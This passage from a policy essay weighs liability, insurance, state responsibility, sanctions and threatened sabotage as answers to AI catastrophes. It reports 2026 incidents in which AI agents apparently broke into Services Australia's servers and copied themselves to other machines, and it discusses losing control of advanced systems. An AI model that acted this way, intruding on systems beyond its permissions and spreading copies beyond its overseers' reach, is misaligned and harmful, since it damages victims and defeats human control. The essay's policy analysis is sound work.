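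Setting *R* to zero would still be a mistake, because a developer that can erase every penalty by reporting promptly has less reason to prevent incidents. Victims should keep their right to compensation, and a company that reports the same failure a third time should pay more than it did the first time.

Experts surveyed by RAND also favoured disclosure over punishment. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists about 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The participants thought incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, were the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They had little enthusiasm for most of the measures, and became more sceptical about their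 feasibility as the survey went on.

The survey is better evidence of what American experts thought was politically possible than of what works. They answered in January and February 2025, well before AI agents had broken into anyone's servers. They doubted that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. That doubt still looks reasonable, but state legislatures and the EU have since introduced mandatory rules. Romanosky and colleagues suggest structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers. Both would make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered.

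### Damage too large and penalties too late

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". In a catastrophe, however, even the richest company cannot pay for the damage.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it has, so the safeguard saves the company only $1 billion on average, and the company has no financial reason to buy it. Raising the fine would not change this, since the company would be bankrupt either way.

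Nuclear law deals with part of this problem by requiring operators to carry insurance. In the United States, insurance and a pool funded by all reactor owners cover about $16 billion for one accident, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any damage beyond that. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate-sized AI incidents, because insurers would charge careless developers more, but no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss.

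The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. This is a clever way around the limit, but it raises *R*, and developers would have more reason to hide the near misses that other people most need to learn from. Awarding the extra damages only against companies that failed to report would avoid this conflict.

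Penalties may also come too late, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to impose them. After the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court reduced the award to $2.5 billion, and the US Supreme Court cut it to about $500 million in 2008. By then, most of the managers who might have bought better safeguards had left.

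Regulators can reduce both problems by penalising missing precautions instead of damage. They can start fining a company daily in the week it refuses an independent check, before any system has escaped. Australia's planned regulator would be able to penalise such refusals. But it is hard to know which precautions to require, because nobody has a tested method for keeping a highly capable system under control.

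### What a state owes its neighbours

If a company cannot pay, its victims abroad may turn to its government. But under international law, a private act counts as the state's own only in limited circumstances, mainly when the state directed or controlled the act or later adopted it. OpenAI's break-in at Services Australia was therefore not an attack by the United States on Australia.

A state can be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable care. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which sank or captured dozens of Northern merchant ships for the Confederacy. The British government had not ordered the ship, but it had received warnings about the ship's purpose and failed to stop it from leaving port. In 1872 an international tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and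 two other ships.

To hold a state responsible for a private developer's system, a victim would probably have to show that

1. the system caused serious harm in another country
2. the developer was operating on the state's territory or under its control
3. the government knew of the danger, or should have known
4. it had the power to act and did not take reasonable steps
5. those steps would probably have prevented the harm.

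Australia would struggle to bring such a case over Medicare. Albanese himself described the direct effects as minor, and the US government presumably had no specific warning in June. The third condition will be easier to meet next time, because no government with an advanced AI industry can now claim that such a break-in is unforeseeable.

In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on the river between them. It held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them on private operators. The court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform and notify, but not that it had failed to prevent pollution. An AI treaty should similarly give states a clear duty to warn one another, because a missed deadline is far easier to prove than careless regulation.

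A state that could prove a breach might still be unable to bring a case. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the victim would normally need their agreement. A treaty could set a simpler rule, like the one in the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which requires a state to pay for harm its satellites cause on the ground even if it took every precaution. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. Governments with large AI industries would be reluctant to accept such a rule because they would bear most of the cost.

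Sanctions are better suited to a government that knows copies are running on its territory and refuses to disconnect them. Other governments would be making a specific demand that it could meet the same day, and sanctions have worked more often when the demand is modest. But sanctions would be useless if they took the usual months to negotiate. Treaty members could prepare a short list of measures, such as suspending chip exports, that start automatically after a refusal and end as soon as the machines are off.

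### Threatening to sabotage dangerous projects

A more drastic idea is to threaten an AI project before anyone loses control of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers already face such a threat. A state that races towards AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks may lose control of the system and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals have reason to sabotage the project in either case, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

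The threat of sabotage is aimed at people, who can understand it and change their plans, so it avoids the problem of deterring an AI system. Sabotage also doesn't require a vote in the Security Council, and neither do the attacks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow.

But a rival has to recognise the danger in advance. Spies can find a large data centre, but they may not be able to tell whether the model inside is about to become dangerous or is just a better chatbot. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable act, AI systems improve in many steps, and a nervous government might treat any of them as the last before a system becomes dangerous. A state that was falling behind could also claim to fear a loss of control as a pretext for crippling a competitor.

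Sabotage may fail as well. Suppose a state stores copies of its model at ten sites and an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The surviving project would probably move somewhere better hidden, and its managers might skip safety tests to finish before the next attack. Strikes on data centres could also start a war between nuclear powers.

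Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs care, and they recommend clearly communicated escalation steps, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what is happening inside them. Transparency would help most, because it would make an attack based on a mistake less likely. But governments that trusted one another enough to allow it could probably also agree on inspections, and would then have less need to threaten sabotage.

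The threat would also not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because OpenAI was running routine tests and research tasks, which no rival would have considered worth a war. Attacking the developer's data centre after an agent had copied itself elsewhere would not stop the copies, and it could destroy the logs that responders needed to find them.
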